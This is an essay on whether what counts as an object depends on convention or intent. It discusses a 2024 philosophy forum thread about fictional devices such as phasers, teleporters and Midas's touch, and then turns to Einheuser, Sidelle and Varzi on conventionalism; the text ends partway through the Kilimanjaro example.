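# Whether a device needs intent or convention from outside to know what its target is

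## The question and the two positions

A person standing under an oak points at a twig and asks a companion, "What is that?" The companion could answer "a twig", "a branch" or "an oak". All three answers fit the direction of the finger, because the twig is part of the branch and the branch is part of the tree. The companion usually guesses right, but it is harder to say what makes the guess right. Some philosophers hold that the world contains only matter, which people divide into things like twigs and oaks in ways that suit them. Others hold that at least some things have limits that don't depend on what anyone thinks or says.

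The dispute belongs to metaphysics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what there is. It becomes practical when a machine takes the companion's place and has only "this" or "that" to go on. In *Is there any physical basis for what constitutes a 'thing' or 'object'?*, a post on an online philosophy forum, noAxioms (2024) used fictional devices of that sort to argue that what counts as an object is "entirely a matter of language/convention".

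Philosophers sometimes use "object" for anything one can think or talk about, numbers and colours included, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Object* discusses at length. In the dispute about twigs and oaks the word has a narrower sense: a single material thing with limits in space and time. *Indication* is the act of singling out such a thing by pointing, touching, clicking or attaching something to it, without describing it. The twig, the branch and the oak are the *candidate objects* for the one act of pointing. "What is that?" then runs together four questions:

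1. Which objects exist? Is there a twig there at all, and an oak, and perhaps other things that nobody has a word for?
2. Where does each one end? How far back along the wood does the twig go before it is branch?
3. Which of them did the finger indicate?
4. What would count as getting it wrong?

Peter van Inwagen sharpened the question about existence by asking under what conditions several things make up one further thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on objects lists some candidate answers. None of them mentions what anybody thinks, and they give different results for the oak. If contact is enough, the oak's cells make up an oak, but the oak and a hand resting on its bark also make up something. If the parts have to be caught up in a life, there is an oak but, strictly, no twig, since a twig is not an organism. If things never make up anything further, there are only partless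 particles arranged in the shape of a tree. If they always do, the trunk and a dog lying beside it form one object, which the encyclopedia's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) calls a "trog".

Limits raise a separate difficulty. The twig's bark meets a different material, the air, but its wood continues into the branch without a break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) calls a boundary "natural" only if it rests on a physical break or difference in quality, and calls the rest "artificial", such as the border between Maryland and Pennsylvania. The twig seems to have a natural boundary with the air and an artificial one with the branch. Even the natural one looks less secure under magnification, where the surface of the bark becomes a collection of particles. Objects also have limits in time, and it is no easier to say when an acorn has become an oak.

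Even if all of that is settled, the finger still points at several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ordinary objects imagines an archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar tool, gestures at it and names it a "woodpick". The tool is in front of her, but so are its handle and the surface that faces her, and the tool is also an artifact and a piece of equipment. Something other than the gesture has to explain why "woodpick" came to stand for woodpicks. Saying that the gesture picks out whatever occupies a certain place does not help much, because two distinct objects can overlap or occupy the same place, as *Demonstration and Communication* points out. Watching what people do next may not help either. As *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference* summarises his argument, the American philosopher W. V. Quine held that no behavioural evidence could show that a foreign word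 is true of rabbits rather than of "undetached parts of rabbits".

The companion can go wrong by talking about the oak when the question was about the twig, or by picking out the right piece of wood but mistaking it for ash. Counting either as an error requires a standard, and something has to supply that standard.

### Conventionalism, realism and the mixed view

*Conventionalism* is the view that which objects there are, or where they end, depends on conventions or other human ways of thinking. Tahko (2012), in *Boundaries in Reality*, describes the extreme form, which covers everything, in order to attack it. On this view, the world is "dough" that we can cut in many ways, all neutral about the structure of reality, and our psychological biases determine which cuts we make. Tahko traces the outlook to Hilary Putnam and Michael Dummett and takes Achille Varzi to be its main recent defender.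 Varzi (2011), in *Boundaries, Conventions, and Realism*, asks whether every boundary, and hence every object, comes from our cognitive biases and social practices. A passage that Tahko quotes is more guarded than the label suggests, since it describes extreme conventionalism as the edge of a precipice and belief in genuine boundaries as naive.

Conventionalists claim that what makes something one oak, and the same oak next year, depends on us. They can still accept that there are oaks. Denying that there are oaks is a different view, often called eliminativism, and many eliminativists reach it through puzzles about parts and wholes that have little to do with convention.

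*Realism about objects* is the view that at least some objects and kinds, with their limits, exist independently of intent and convention. Realists often appeal to *physical kinds* such as water and gold, whose members are alike regardless of how anyone classifies them. According to Tahko, traditional realists would also include apples, cats, mountains and stars, but realism does not require all of these. Extreme conventionalism is a claim about all objects, so one good counterexample would refute it and establish realism. Tahko makes this point and proposes the electron as the example.

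Most people would say that money depends on convention and molecules do not. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, whereas a water molecule would exist even if nobody had ever classified anything. Tahko calls such mixed views "modest conventionalism", reports that they are fairly common, and sees no conflict between them and realism. They count as realism on the definition just given.

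The mixed view doesn't settle whether the limits of the oak or the twig are natural or conventional, and obvious tests can mislead. Sharpness, for instance, doesn't show that a limit is natural. The fare zones of the London Underground, Tahko's example, are exact, but the authorities could redraw them or might never have introduced them.

### Convention, intent and built-in tendency

When conventionalists write that "we" cut up the world, the pronoun covers several things that can come apart.

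A *convention* is a way of dividing or naming things that a group shares, though the group could have used a different one. Gardeners might agree to call anything thinner than a pencil a twig, but they could just as easily have used a thumb as the measure.

*Intent* is what a particular user or designer means a device, or a companion, to act on. It may be private or brief, and it can go against every existing convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of someone who has heard of the French general and decides to call the hedgehog in the front garden "Napoleon". On Saul Kripke's account, which the entry follows here, the speaker's intention to name the hedgehog gives the old name its new use. No group has agreed to this use, though a convention begins if the neighbours pick the name up. How far reference can rest on something so private is an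 open question. For example, philosophers disagree about which object the person under the oak is asking about if they mean a nest but their finger has drifted to the twig beside it.

Some tendencies are built into a species, such as the human tendency to see a tree and a dog but never a "trog", a single object made up of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ordinary objects explains that communities have conventions against treating things as parts of one object unless they are connected or unified in some way. Those conventions probably come from an innate tendency to perceive only certain bundles of qualities as belonging to a single thing, which was adaptive for creatures like us. This innate tendency isn't anyone's intent, and although every normal human being may share it, it isn't a convention either, because no group adopted it or could choose to replace it.

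The difference affects what counts as evidence. Tahko's statement of conventionalism appeals to psychological biases, and Varzi names cognitive biases alongside social conventions, so a good part of the conventionalist case concerns built-in tendencies rather than conventions in the strict sense. If a child too young to have learned any convention picked out whole objects, that would count against the claim that convention divides the world into objects, but not against the broader claim that human ways of thinking do. It would not establish realism either, since a tendency can be useful without matching any division that the world has on its own.

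### Help at the moment of use, at design and through a history

An imaginary pruning machine can take the companion's place. The gardener points, and the machine cuts. Since it must cut somewhere, it needs a *selection rule*, meaning whatever takes it from an indication to one of the candidate objects. Whether the machine needs outside help depends on when that help would arrive.

The outside help may come at the moment of use, as an instruction, when the gardener points and adds "just the twig". It may have come at the design stage, when an engineer built the machine to cut at the nearest fork. The gardener then only points, and may not even know that there is a rule. Or the help may have come through a history in which nobody wrote a rule about forks. The machine made thousands of trial cuts, a training procedure kept the settings that scored well, and the rule is whatever those settings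 now amount to. Natural selection is a similar history without a trainer. Creatures that grouped their surroundings in useful ways left more offspring, and the grouping became part of how their descendants perceive.

These times do not correspond one-to-one with convention, intent and built-in tendency. An instruction usually expresses one person's intent in conventional words. A rule fixed at design may come from the engineer's own idea or from a custom of the pruning trade. Training brings in the intent of the person who chose the score, although what the machine acquires can differ from what that person hoped to reward. Natural selection involves neither intent nor convention. So a philosopher who says that a device needs intent from outside and an engineer who replies that it runs well unattended may both be right about the same machine, because the philosopher is talking about its design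 and the engineer about its operation.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on pointing suggest that help at the moment of use is never enough by itself. In an example quoted in Speaks (2007), *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, a teacher points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'". The learner could take the word for a name of those nuts. The teacher can say "this *number* is called 'two'", but that helps only someone who already knows the word "number", and any explanation of "number" will use further words. Wittgenstein concludes that pointing explains a word once the word's overall role is clear. On Speaks's reading, naming rests on custom, or training in certain activities. If that is right, an instruction works only on a learner or machine that a design or a history has already prepared for it.

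### Why one answer does not bring the others

A philosopher can accept that all the candidate objects exist, including the twig, the oak, the trog, and the oak minus one leaf. This strong realism makes indication harder, because a pointing finger then has an enormous number of possible targets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ordinary objects, such a view holds that all the objects are already out there and our conventions determine only which of them get our attention. One can therefore hold that objects exist independently of us while accepting that indication depends entirely on us.

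The reverse inference also fails. Travellers can point out a fare zone on a map without any misunderstanding, but this does not show that the zone would exist without the transport authority.

Existence and limits are harder to separate. Gottlob Frege, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on boundaries quotes, thought it could be done. We choose arbitrarily which part of the world's water to mark off as the North Sea, but he held that this doesn't make the sea any less objective. The entry adds that, on such a view, the conditions under which the sea remains the same thing might still depend on us.

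*Modality and objects* (2010) argues that, at least for limits in time, one cannot be a realist about what objects there are and leave it to convention what each of them could survive. Two villages might fell the same hazel to a stump and watch it sprout again, one holding by convention that a tree survives felling and the other that it does not. If there is a single mind-independent hazel and both conventions apply to it, then it both could and could not survive felling. The paper concludes that one must be a conventionalist about both matters or a realist about both. A realist could reply that one village is mistaken, but then convention no longer settles what the tree could survive. Or the realist could say that two trees stood in the same spot and only one could survive the felling, but that brings back the many candidates. So it is disputed whether an object's existence can be separated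 from its limits, while the gap between existence and indication is not in dispute.

Error also requires a *target*, the thing or state that serves as the measure of success or failure. The dot of a laser pointer can clearly rest on the twig, but it has no target, so there is nothing for it to get right or wrong. Suppose the pruning machine, with its built-in rule about forks, cuts off the whole branch. It failed by the gardener's intent, but if the nearest fork was at the trunk, it succeeded by its rule. People can agree about what the finger pointed at, where the twig ends and whether twigs exist, and still disagree about which of those standards applies to the machine.

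## A ray gun, a teleporter and King Midas: devices that must act on "this"

The pruning machine had a rule about forks, and a gardener could ask the engineer what it would cut. The devices that noAxioms collected on The Philosophy Forum in June 2024 also behave as if they had a rule, but the writers who invented them never state it.

A phaser is the hand weapon in *Star Trek*. On its "kill" setting, it makes a man and his clothes vanish but leaves the floor under him. If he is standing on two wooden blocks, they presumably stay behind, since they are not part of him or his outfit. But if each block has a strap, he is wearing sandals, which ought to vanish with him. Nothing about a beam of light explains why a strap should make that difference. If the beam hits an insect on his shirt, perhaps only the insect vanishes, or perhaps the man does too.

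*Doctor Who* has a wrist-worn teleporter that carries its wearer elsewhere at the push of a button. noAxioms imagines strapping it to a wart, as a funny way of removing it, and then to a railing on the roof of a building. The device might take the railing, a piece of the railing or the building. In a later post, the building shares walls and passageways with the rest of a city block, so the device might take the block too. Viewers have a firm idea of what "this" covers when the strap is around a wrist, but not when it is around a railing.

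King Midas, whose touch turns things to gold, became an example two days into the discussion. If he touches a twig, perhaps by accident, the gold could stop at the bark, the twig, the branch, the tree or the forest. It must stop somewhere, because Midas is always touching the air and, as noAxioms remarks, he still breathes air and not gold.

### The argument in steps

noAxioms never numbered the steps, and the sixth one below is mostly left unspoken in the thread. The posts add up to something like this:

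1. The device gets only an indication. A beam lands on a surface, a strap goes round something or a hand touches it, and nobody describes the target.
2. The matter at that place belongs to many collections at once, such as a twig, a branch, a tree and a forest.
3. Physics does not favour any of these collections over the others.
4. So the indication and the laws of physics together do not select one of them.
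5. When people select one, they rely on language, custom or purpose.
6. If physics does not select an object, there is no object there apart from the one that people select.
7. So what counts as an object is entirely convention.

The first premise is strict. A gun could contain a computer, but noAxioms points out that the beam removes the man, so the beam must determine where he ends. Even pointing the gun is imprecise, since a beam aimed at a small insect on a shirt will drift onto the shirt if it stays on for half a second.

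For the third premise, noAxioms borrows an argument from Galileo. Two equal weights fall side by side, and then someone joins them with a very fine thread. If heavier objects fell faster, the joined pair would speed up, because it would now be one object of twice the weight. Galileo used this absurd result to argue that heavy and light things fall alike. noAxioms adds that if the thread did speed up the fall, physics would contain a test for where objects end, because anyone could drop two things and time the fall to find out whether they made up one object. The thread makes no difference, so this test never reveals a boundary.

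The fifth premise uses "convention" loosely. Pressed by other users, noAxioms agreed that dinosaurs told predators from prey and that a gull picks the eyes out of a carcass without having a word for eyes. The gull's habit is a built-in or learned tendency, not a convention. By 30 June noAxioms preferred the term "ideal", meaning constructed by a mind. The conclusion therefore changes from the opening post's claim about language to the broader claim that objects depend on minds.

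### How much the touch leaves out

The gap between an indication and an object has a size, and a toy case shows how to measure it. Suppose that Midas touches one particle in a lump of ten, and that any collection of particles may be an object. Each of the other nine particles can be in the object or out of it, so the number of collections that contain the touched particle is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁹ = 512.

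A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each answer halves the number of remaining collections, from 512 to 256 to 128 and so on, until nine answers leave one. The touch therefore leaves nine bits missing. It supplied only about one bit itself, since ten particles form 1,023 collections (leaving out the empty one) and the touch ruled out the 511 that don't contain the touched particle.

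For a lump of *n* particles, *n* − 1 bits are missing. A ten-gram twig contains nearly 10²⁴ atoms, so picking out one collection of them could take nearly 10²⁴ bits, enough to fill about a hundred billion one-terabyte drives.

A realist can object that most of these collections are not objects. Suppose the only real candidates are the twig, the branch, the tree and the forest. Choosing among the four takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits. That is far less information than choosing among all the collections would take, but Midas's finger still does not supply it.

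A realism that recognizes fewer objects would close the gap only if nothing existed except partless particles. The touched particle would then be the only candidate, and Midas would get a speck of gold too small to see. On the view that parts make up something only when they together form a living thing, the oak exists but the twig does not. A finger on a living part of the oak would still leave the oak, a cell and a particle as candidates, and picking one would take about 1.6 bits of information.

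A realist at the other extreme accepts that every collection is an object, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A conventionalist who says that any collection becomes an object if people treat it as one has the same 512 candidates. Although the two disagree about what exists, both need nine more bits of information than the touch provides to identify the target. The size of this gap therefore depends on how many candidates there are, not on what makes them objects.

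The missing bits can be supplied before the device is used. A rule such as "take the second smallest candidate" supplies both in advance, for every twig that Midas will ever touch. The candidates also aren't always equally likely. If Midas means the tree 97 times in 100, and each of the other three once in 100, the average number of missing bits falls from two to about a quarter. But his tendency to mean the tree is a fact about Midas, which a physicist couldn't discover by examining the twig.

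### From "does not select" to "nothing to select"

The argument moves from what a touch can do, in the steps up to step 4, to what exists, in step 6. A set of Russian dolls shows how large a jump that is. If someone points at five nested dolls and says "that doll", the line of the finger runs through all five, so the gesture doesn't determine which one is meant. Nobody would conclude from this that there were no dolls, since anyone can open the set and line up all five.

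On 27 June, noAxioms remarked that if physics did single out certain sets of particles, those sets would have to be disjoint, with no particle belonging to two of them, to avoid a contradiction. The five dolls are disjoint, and a finger that *touches* them, unlike one that points at them, is in contact with only the outermost doll. So perhaps touch does determine the target, and the example fails.

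But Russian dolls open at the waist. A finger on the painted headscarf touches the upper half of the outer doll, the whole outer doll and the set of five. These overlap, since the upper half is part of the doll and the doll is part of the set. A child could lose the half, a collector could repaint the doll and a shop could sell the set. Touching the headscarf doesn't single out one of the three, but that is no reason to doubt that all three exist.

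There seems to be no contradiction in one piece of wood belonging to all three, just as a thumb belongs to both a hand and a body. The trouble comes from the working definition that noAxioms gave when another user asked for one. For the purposes of the thread, an object is all of whatever someone indicates and nothing more. If one touch indicated both the half and the doll, the object would have to stop at the waist and also not stop there. But this definition makes indication part of what "object" means, so step 6 becomes true by definition. The conclusion is then the much weaker claim that which object someone has *indicated* depends on convention, and a realist can accept that.

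The dolls do not prove realism. noAxioms holds that there are no "objects themselves" without a convention, and would presumably say the same of dolls. The example shows only that the failure of a touch is not evidence for either side, since a touch will fail both if overlapping objects exist independently of anyone's thinking, because it cannot choose among them, and if no objects exist independently.

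One kind of realism predicts a different result. It holds that matter is already divided into objects that never overlap, so every particle belongs to exactly one object. A touch would then always select something, and a device that traced the edges of whatever it touched would make sense. Phasers and Midas provide a good argument against this view, but few realists hold it, since most think that a branch is an object and also part of a tree.

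### A fixed volume, or a guess at what the user means

jkop, Banno and colleagues, the other users in the thread, mostly went after the earlier premises. Some defended a favoured answer for Midas. A user called NotAristotle said that the whole tree would turn to gold, because neither a branch nor a forest stands alone as a tree does. noAxioms asked why the twig was wrong if Midas had meant the twig, and how he had avoided touching the forest. When jkop said that forces bind the parts of a gutter into a whole, noAxioms replied that Earth also pulls on planets in the Andromeda galaxy. jkop then turned to molecules, whose atoms are bound together whatever anyone calls them, and contrasted them with money, which exists only through convention.

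Other replies described devices that would work without any favoured answer to what "this" is. noAxioms had already mentioned one in the opening post. In the *Terminator* films, time travel takes whatever is inside a sphere about 1.3 metres across, a volume of about 1.15 cubic metres. Any part of a traveller that sticks out of the sphere, such as a wart, stays behind. The time machine in *Back to the Future* similarly takes itself and whatever it encloses.

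A teleporter that moves a fixed volume does not need a definition of a person or any other object. The indication sets the centre of the sphere and the design sets the radius, which together determine what is moved in every case, including those the designer never imagined. A hole punch works on the same principle. But the sphere cuts through anything that crosses its surface, so the traveller may arrive with half a door frame or without a foot. If the user wanted to move the traveller and nothing else, the device succeeds only if the traveller stands entirely inside the sphere and clear of other objects.

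So fixed-volume devices show that a machine can act on "this" without help at the moment of use and without being able to tell objects apart, but not that it will act on the thing the user had in mind. noAxioms also noticed that the problem comes up again in the same films. The liquid-metal robot in the second *Terminator* film can imitate whatever it touches. If it touches one half of a pipe, it might imitate that half, the whole pipe or the plumbing of an entire city.

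Another way to settle what the target is would be to make the device smarter. ENOAH, another user, supposed that by the twenty-third century a phaser would contain everything a reasonable person knows and would do what such a person would expect. noAxioms asked what it would do with a teapot, or with a spider on Captain Kirk's chest when there was no time to explain. ENOAH answered that the person firing could say "spider only". Someone else suggested telling an AI what to shoot. noAxioms replied to all of these, and to a point about software that reads number plates, that such devices work because someone has conveyed an intent to them, in words or through programming, while the puzzle was about devices that receive no such intent.

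That is fair as a reading of premise 1. But noAxioms also says that a device that can parse language "ceases to be physical", which can't be right as it stands. A computer inside a phaser would be as physical as the trigger, and later in the thread noAxioms calls the mind "as physical as anything else". noAxioms is using "physical" to mean both made of matter and free of human convention. A smart phaser is physical only in the first sense. The argument needs only the second, and would be clearer without the first.

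### Drain cleaner, heat rays and enzymes

Real devices often stop at the right place without a fixed volume or any information about the people using them. Count Timothy von Icarus, another user, pointed out that drain cleaner, for example, dissolves hair and soap scum but leaves a metal pipe alone, so its chemistry separates the clog from the pipe. noAxioms called the example very relevant but objected that hair and soap scum are bulk substances, not objects.

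A user called ucarr proposed a heat-ray gun with three settings. The middle setting goes no higher than the temperature at which notebook paper catches fire. Someone fires it at a paper poster in an iron frame, and the poster burns to black flakes while the frame survives. Paper ignites near 230 °C and iron melts at 1,538 °C, so any temperature in the range of about 1,300 degrees between them would give much the same result.

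noAxioms replied that the poster would not burst into flames all at once. It would catch fire where the ray landed, the fire would spread, and the thing that stopped it would be the frame, not the gun. That is true, but it is an awkward thing for noAxioms to say. The frame is a physical thing, and it stops the fire because of what iron is like. If the frame marks a limit, then physics is not as silent about limits as premise 3 suggests.

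A grass fire can start with lightning and stop at a river without anyone setting it up, unlike the frame, which somebody made and hung there. No group agreed that grass should burn and water should not, and no group could change that by agreement.

The fire burned exactly one poster because ucarr had put exactly one poster in the frame. Fire follows unbroken paper, whether that paper is one poster, part of one or several. If someone put two posters edge to edge inside the frame, the fire would cross from one to the other. If someone cut a wide strip out of the middle of a single poster, half of it might survive. If the same ray hit Midas's twig in a dry summer, the fire would probably spread to the whole forest.

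So the heat ray and the drain cleaner select *stuff*, and they select an object only when the edge of the stuff coincides with the edge of the object. This concedes less to conventionalism than it may seem to, because the edge of the stuff doesn't depend on anyone's decision. For many objects, such as a pipe in the air or a stone in a pond, the two edges also roughly coincide.

Someone also had to choose the setting. At 200 °C the ray leaves both the paper and the iron frame intact, at 300 °C it destroys the paper, and at 1,600 °C it melts the frame as well. The person at the dial chooses which difference between the materials will matter but doesn't create it, since no agreement among engineers could make iron melt at 230 °C. Where the damage stops depends on both the intent that fixed the temperature and the physical fact of what happens at that temperature.

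Count Timothy von Icarus had suggested that engineers can calibrate instruments such as sonar so that echoes come back only from the sort of thing they are looking for. noAxioms agreed that this was a good example, but noted that naval sonar picks up whales when the navy wants submarines. The sonar is working exactly as its physics dictates when it detects a whale, and the echo is a false alarm only because the navy was looking for submarines.

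Another user, fdrake, complained that people go "from physics to language without thinking about it", when chemistry and biology lie in between. He or she argued that what counts as an object depends on context, and that a process can be the context. The example was amylase, the enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. Its binding site has a shape and charges that fit starch and not most other things, which, on this view, makes starch an object *for* that process, whatever anyone thinks about it. The fit evolved, so nobody had to set the target with a dial.

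noAxioms liked this better than most of the replies, and granted that chemistry treats small molecules as objects. For large molecules, noAxioms added, the unit is more like a site on the molecule. Starch is in fact a case of this. It is a chain of hundreds or thousands of glucose units, and amylase holds a short stretch of the chain and cuts a bond in it. The process picks out a stretch and a bond, and the starch molecule as a whole hardly comes into it. fdrake's first version of the example had used sucrose, which amylase does not break down. But a different enzyme does, and it makes the point better, because a sucrose molecule is small enough for the enzyme to take it one whole molecule at a time.

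This also gives a way to tell objects from stuff. Half of the hair in a drain is still hair, so drain cleaner acts on it in the same way, but half a sucrose molecule is no longer sucrose, and the enzyme has nothing to split. It is reasonable to say that a process selects objects when it works in whole units, as the enzyme does. But the answer can change with scale. Drain cleaner dissolves hair by breaking bonds in its protein, so at the scale of those bonds it also acts on units, though it never acts on the clog as a unit.

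### The loaded truck

In the opening post, noAxioms asked whether a truck weighs more when it is loaded. Most people would say yes, but someone who distinguishes the truck from its cargo could say the truck's weight hasn't changed. The weight of "the truck" therefore depends on language. fdrake answered that it also depends on what is happening to the truck. In a collision, the truck and its load behave as one body with their combined mass, but when someone unloads the truck, they behave as two bodies.

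noAxioms objected that the momentum transferred in a collision is almost the same whether the truck is empty or carries twice its own weight. A calculation shows that both of them have a point. Let a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 20 metres per second run into a stationary truck with its brakes off, and let the two stick together.

| | Empty truck (10,000 kg) | Truck with load (30,000 kg) |
|---|---|---|
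| Speed after the collision | 2.6 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| Momentum the truck takes up | about 26,100 kg·m/s | about 28,600 kg·m/s |

The momentum differs by only a tenth, as noAxioms said. But the loaded truck moves off at just over a third of the speed, and that difference doesn't depend on how people speak.

These figures assume that the load is tied down. If it could slide without friction, the collision would go as if the truck were empty, and the load would stay where it was while the truck moved under it. Straps make the truck and load act as one body in the collision because they transmit force. By contrast, the straps on the wooden blocks seemed arbitrary because nothing in the phaser's workings could explain why they mattered.

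This also limits what Galileo's thread can show. Gravity accelerates both weights equally, so in free fall the thread carries no force and joining the weights makes no difference. A collision pushes on one part and moves the rest only through the joints, so it can show how an object holds together in a way that dropping it can't.

noAxioms had a different complaint about unloading, which was that people do it for a purpose. fdrake replied that the purpose doesn't stop it from being *true* that someone unloaded the truck. A simpler reply is that a purpose isn't necessary. If a truck with an open tailgate and a loose load pulls away too sharply, the load falls out, and the truck and its load are then two separate bodies, though nobody meant to separate them.

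None of this yields a single correct list of objects. noAxioms considers the idea that an object is whatever comes along when someone pulls on it, and notes that pulling on a tree might bring away a twig or a whole stand of trees, depending on where it breaks. A gentle tug and a hard jerk on the same twig can have different results. Objects of fdrake's kind are therefore relative to a process, and there are as many ways of dividing up the tree as there are processes acting on it. This is different from being relative to a convention, because the wood determines what comes away with a given tug.

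Count Timothy von Icarus suspected that the problem with the Midas example was the magic, and noAxioms answered that such devices have to be magical, because if the thing could be done there would be a real example. The problem may instead be that the myth doesn't say how the gold spreads. Suppose it travelled through living wood and stopped at air, soil and dead tissue. Where it stopped would then be an ordinary fact about the tree, and Midas might be surprised to discover it. If he had wanted only the twig, the gold would have gone too far. The mechanism determines where the gold stops, but whether that is the wrong place depends on something else, in this case what Midas wanted.

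Late in the discussion, on 4 July, noAxioms offered two examples that go against the opening claim. A plant that receives a grain of pollen can mark off that one grain, which a beam of light can't do. Since the plant has no ideas, the pollen is an object for it physically and not just as an idea. noAxioms added that DNA also carries information without depending on anyone's ideas, and wrote, "So there are examples out there." If these examples hold, the conclusion can't keep the word "entirely", but noAxioms never revised it.

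## Mountains: whether objects would exist without our conventions

Conventionalism also faces a much simpler objection than the pollen and DNA examples, one that uses only geography. If conventions settle which objects exist, then Africa would have had no mountains under suitably different conventions. But how people speak and think doesn't affect the shape of Africa, so conventionalism is false.

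Barry Stroud used this example in 1984, and other philosophers have made similar arguments against other conventionalist views. Einheuser (2006), in *Counterconventional Conditionals*, accepts that the sentence about Africa is absurd as people ordinarily understand it. She replies that it can also be understood another way, and that conventionalists need it to be true only in that sense.

### Two ways to change a convention

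In Einheuser's reconstruction of conventionalism, a possible world is a pair ⟨*s*, *c*⟩ of a substratum and a carving. The *substratum* is the stuff that is there before any conventional division. A *carving* is a function that takes a substratum and returns a collection of objects, and it corresponds to a set of human practices for dividing the stuff up. The actual world pairs the actual stuff with our own carving.

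The stuff limits which objects a carving can yield. If all the land in Africa were at one height, no carving would yield an African mountain. Einheuser uses "mountainous" for the features of the stuff, such as high elevation, that allow but don't force a carving to yield mountains. So a conventionalist doesn't have to say that witches would exist if people looked at the world in the right way.

"Had our conventions been different" is ambiguous, because people are part of the world they carve and their habits of speech and thought are features of the stuff. The phrase can mean that the stuff is different, because it contains people who talk differently, or that the stuff is the same and a different carving applies to it.

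The Slopers are an imaginary people who have words for every slope, ledge and valley but never treat a whole rise as one thing. The table shows whether Africa has mountains, depending on what matter is there and whose way of dividing it into objects we use.

| The stuff | By our carving | By the Slopers' carving | By the carving of whoever lives there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa as it is, and us | yes | no | yes |
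| Africa as it is, and Slopers in our place | yes | no | no |
| A flat Africa, and us | no | no | no |
| Africa as it is, and no people anywhere | yes | no | no |

The critic starts in the top left cell and moves down one row. Slopers now live in our place, but we still judge by our own carving, so Africa still has its mountains and the sentence is false. The conventionalist instead moves one column to the right from the same cell. The stuff stays the same, but the Slopers' carving yields no mountains, so the sentence is true. Einheuser calls a sentence understood in this second way a *counterconventional conditional*. The sentence is also true if we change both ingredients, imagining a world of Slopers and judging it as they would.

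The sentence sounds absurd because people normally judge imaginary situations by their own way of carving the world into objects. Einheuser compares it to a remark made in sunny Cambridge while it rains in Chicago: "If I had written this in Chicago, then it would now be raining here." The remark is false because "here" still means Cambridge, even though what "here" stands for depends on where the speaker is.

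The bottom row of the table concerns a related objection, that if conventionalism were true, a world without people would have no objects. By our carving, an Africa without people has mountains. Einheuser assigns that world an empty carving because nobody is there to use one, and it lacks mountains only by that carving. Conventionalists can still judge the distant past by their own carving, as everyone does.

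Einheuser defends the coherence of conventionalism, but she allows that it may be false in the areas that matter most to its supporters. On her account, the counterconventional sentence is true if there are possible practices under which people would judge that Africa has no mountains. A realist can accept that, since Slopers are possible. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, describe such conditionals as shifting the interpretation of words, and extend the treatment to the vocabulary of logic. A realist can accept these shifts too. Realists and conventionalists disagree over whether a carving *yields* mountains or only sorts mountains that are there anyway.

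The nature of the stuff also matters. In one of Einheuser's examples, the stuff is the physical particles spread over space and time, and larger objects are carved out of them. But particles are themselves objects, so this view combines conventionalism about mountains with realism about particles. Someone who thinks that *all* objects are conventional needs stuff with no objects in it, and a way to describe it. Sidelle (2002), in *Is There a True Metaphysics of Material Objects?*, points to a "feature-placing" language that two other philosophers have proposed. "It is raining" reports rain at a place without naming a thing that rains, and perhaps "it is mountainous here" could work the same way.

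### A dog loses its tail

So far the conventionalist has only answered an objection. According to *Conventionalism* (Einheuser 2003), one motive for the view is that some philosophical disputes never end, while disputes in the empirical sciences usually do. Sidelle's argument explains why disputes about material objects might be among those that never end.

Suppose that a 20 kg dog loses a tail weighing 200 g. Philosophers can describe what happened in at least five ways:

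- Common sense has one dog, which survives and is now slightly lighter.
- For a *mereological essentialist*, who holds that objects cannot lose parts, one dog-shaped sum of matter has replaced another, slightly larger one. No dog has ever survived the loss of its tail.
- For a *four-dimensionalist*, who holds that objects stretch through time as they do through space, the dog is a long object with an early part that has a tail and a later part that doesn't.
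- For van Inwagen, who accepts only partless particles and living organisms, the dog survives, but strictly there never was a tail.
- For a *nihilist*, there is no dog, only matter in the shape of one.

On every description, the scales show 20 kg before the accident and 19.8 kg after it, with 0.2 kg on the floor. But each description raises a problem. Common sense seems to put two things in the same place, the dog and the mass of matter that makes it up, since the matter can outlast the dog. The mereological essentialist has to explain what people mean when they say they have had the same dog for years, and can say that "dog" applies to one sum after another in a series. Sidelle calls a view together with such repairs a "package", and argues that each package can coherently describe any arrangement of matter.

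The rules of English for words like "same" and "object" might make one of the packages true. In that case the dispute is about language, and Sidelle thinks that no package wins, because each keeps some of our convictions by giving up others. Or there might be a further fact, beyond the matter, its properties and its causal relations, about whether it is *really* the same dog. Such a fact would have to hold necessarily, since nobody thinks that objects merely happen to survive the loss of parts in our world but might not have. Yet Sidelle argues that if we understand these further facts at all, we can imagine them making any of the packages true, and then it is hard to see how one package could be necessary and the others impossible. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter, and adds that if there were one, it would be a matter of convention.

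A realist could answer that the packages fit the evidence equally well only because the evidence is limited. Nobody will ever know whether a certain oak had an odd number of leaves on a certain day in 1400, but it either did or didn't. The comparison doesn't quite work, though, because everyone understands the difference between an odd and an even number of leaves. Sidelle complains that nobody can say what the difference would be for the dog, except by repeating the two descriptions.

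The step about necessity is easier to resist. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O, although people can imagine that it isn't. Sidelle replies that there is a real possibility behind this mistake, such as a liquid that behaves like water but has a different composition, and that there is no similar possibility for the rejected packages. But this assumes that every necessary truth must have such a possibility behind the mistake of imagining it false, which a realist need not accept. It also seems to Sidelle that whether matter has smallest parts is a genuine scientific question, so not every claim about what there is comes down to a choice of package.

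### Where Kilimanjaro ends

Achille Varzi argues for conventionalism from boundaries rather than from rival theories. If people draw a boundary, they seem also to decide which thing lies inside it. Kilimanjaro's summit is at 5,895 metres, but no line in the rock marks where the mountain begins. Suppose two surveyors treat it as a cone, and one puts the foot at 900 metres and the other at 1,800. Their mountains are 4,995 and 4,095 metres tall. The volume of cones of the same shape varies with the cube of their height, and (4,995 / 4,095)³ is about 1.8, so the first surveyor's mountain contains about 80 per cent more rock.

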